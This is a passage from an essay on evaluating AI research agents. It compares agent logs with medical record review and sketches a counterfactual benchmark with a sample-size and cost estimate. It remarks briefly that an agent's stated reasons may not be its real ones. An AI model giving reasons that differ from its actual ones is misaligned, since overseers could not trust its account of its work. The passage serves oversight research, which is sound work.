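**Records** are the one condition that is clearly better for reviewing research agents than for reviewing medical care. Brennan and colleagues reviewed 96% of the records in their sample, but a medical record contains only what busy staff chose to write down. A patient may have asked for limited treatment without anyone noting it. An agent's log includes its commands and their results, so reviewers can grade individual decisions in more detail for agents than for doctors, even if the agent's stated reasons aren't always the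 real ones.

Reviewers can miss things even in more complete records. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a hospital committee that reviewed the same records again found more adverse events the second time. Training can reduce such oversights. For the US deaths that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues reanalysed, the trainers allowed for differences of opinion but tried to prevent disagreements caused by a reviewer missing a page or misunderstanding the form. The same aim is realistic for people who grade research, where some differences of taste are legitimate.

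A team can rerun an agent's decision by restoring its files and restarting it from the same moment, which is impossible with a patient. The team could use this to build a research version of the random-sale benchmark. For each selected decision, experts would list the reasonable options without knowing which one the agent took. The team would pick one of the other options at random, have a copy of the agent pursue it for a day, and compare the result with what the original agent achieved in the day after the decision.

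Suppose that the agent's own choices beat the random alternatives by 0.5 points of accuracy on average, and that the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points. The number of independent decision points that the team needs for an 80% chance of detecting the advantage is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 / 0.5)² = 7.84 × 16 ≈ 125

At $200 of model calls per day, roughly what the agents in the shadow evaluations used, 125 extra days would cost about $25,000, excluding processors. A large laboratory could afford that, but 125 days is a tiny sample compared with 2 million sales. The list of options also matters more than in finance. Every stock in a portfolio had already passed the manager's own selection, but a list of research options could contain weak ideas that would make any agent's choice look good. A single day also favours ideas that produce quick results, so an agent that started a slow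 but valuable experiment could score below a random choice that gained half a point by the evening.
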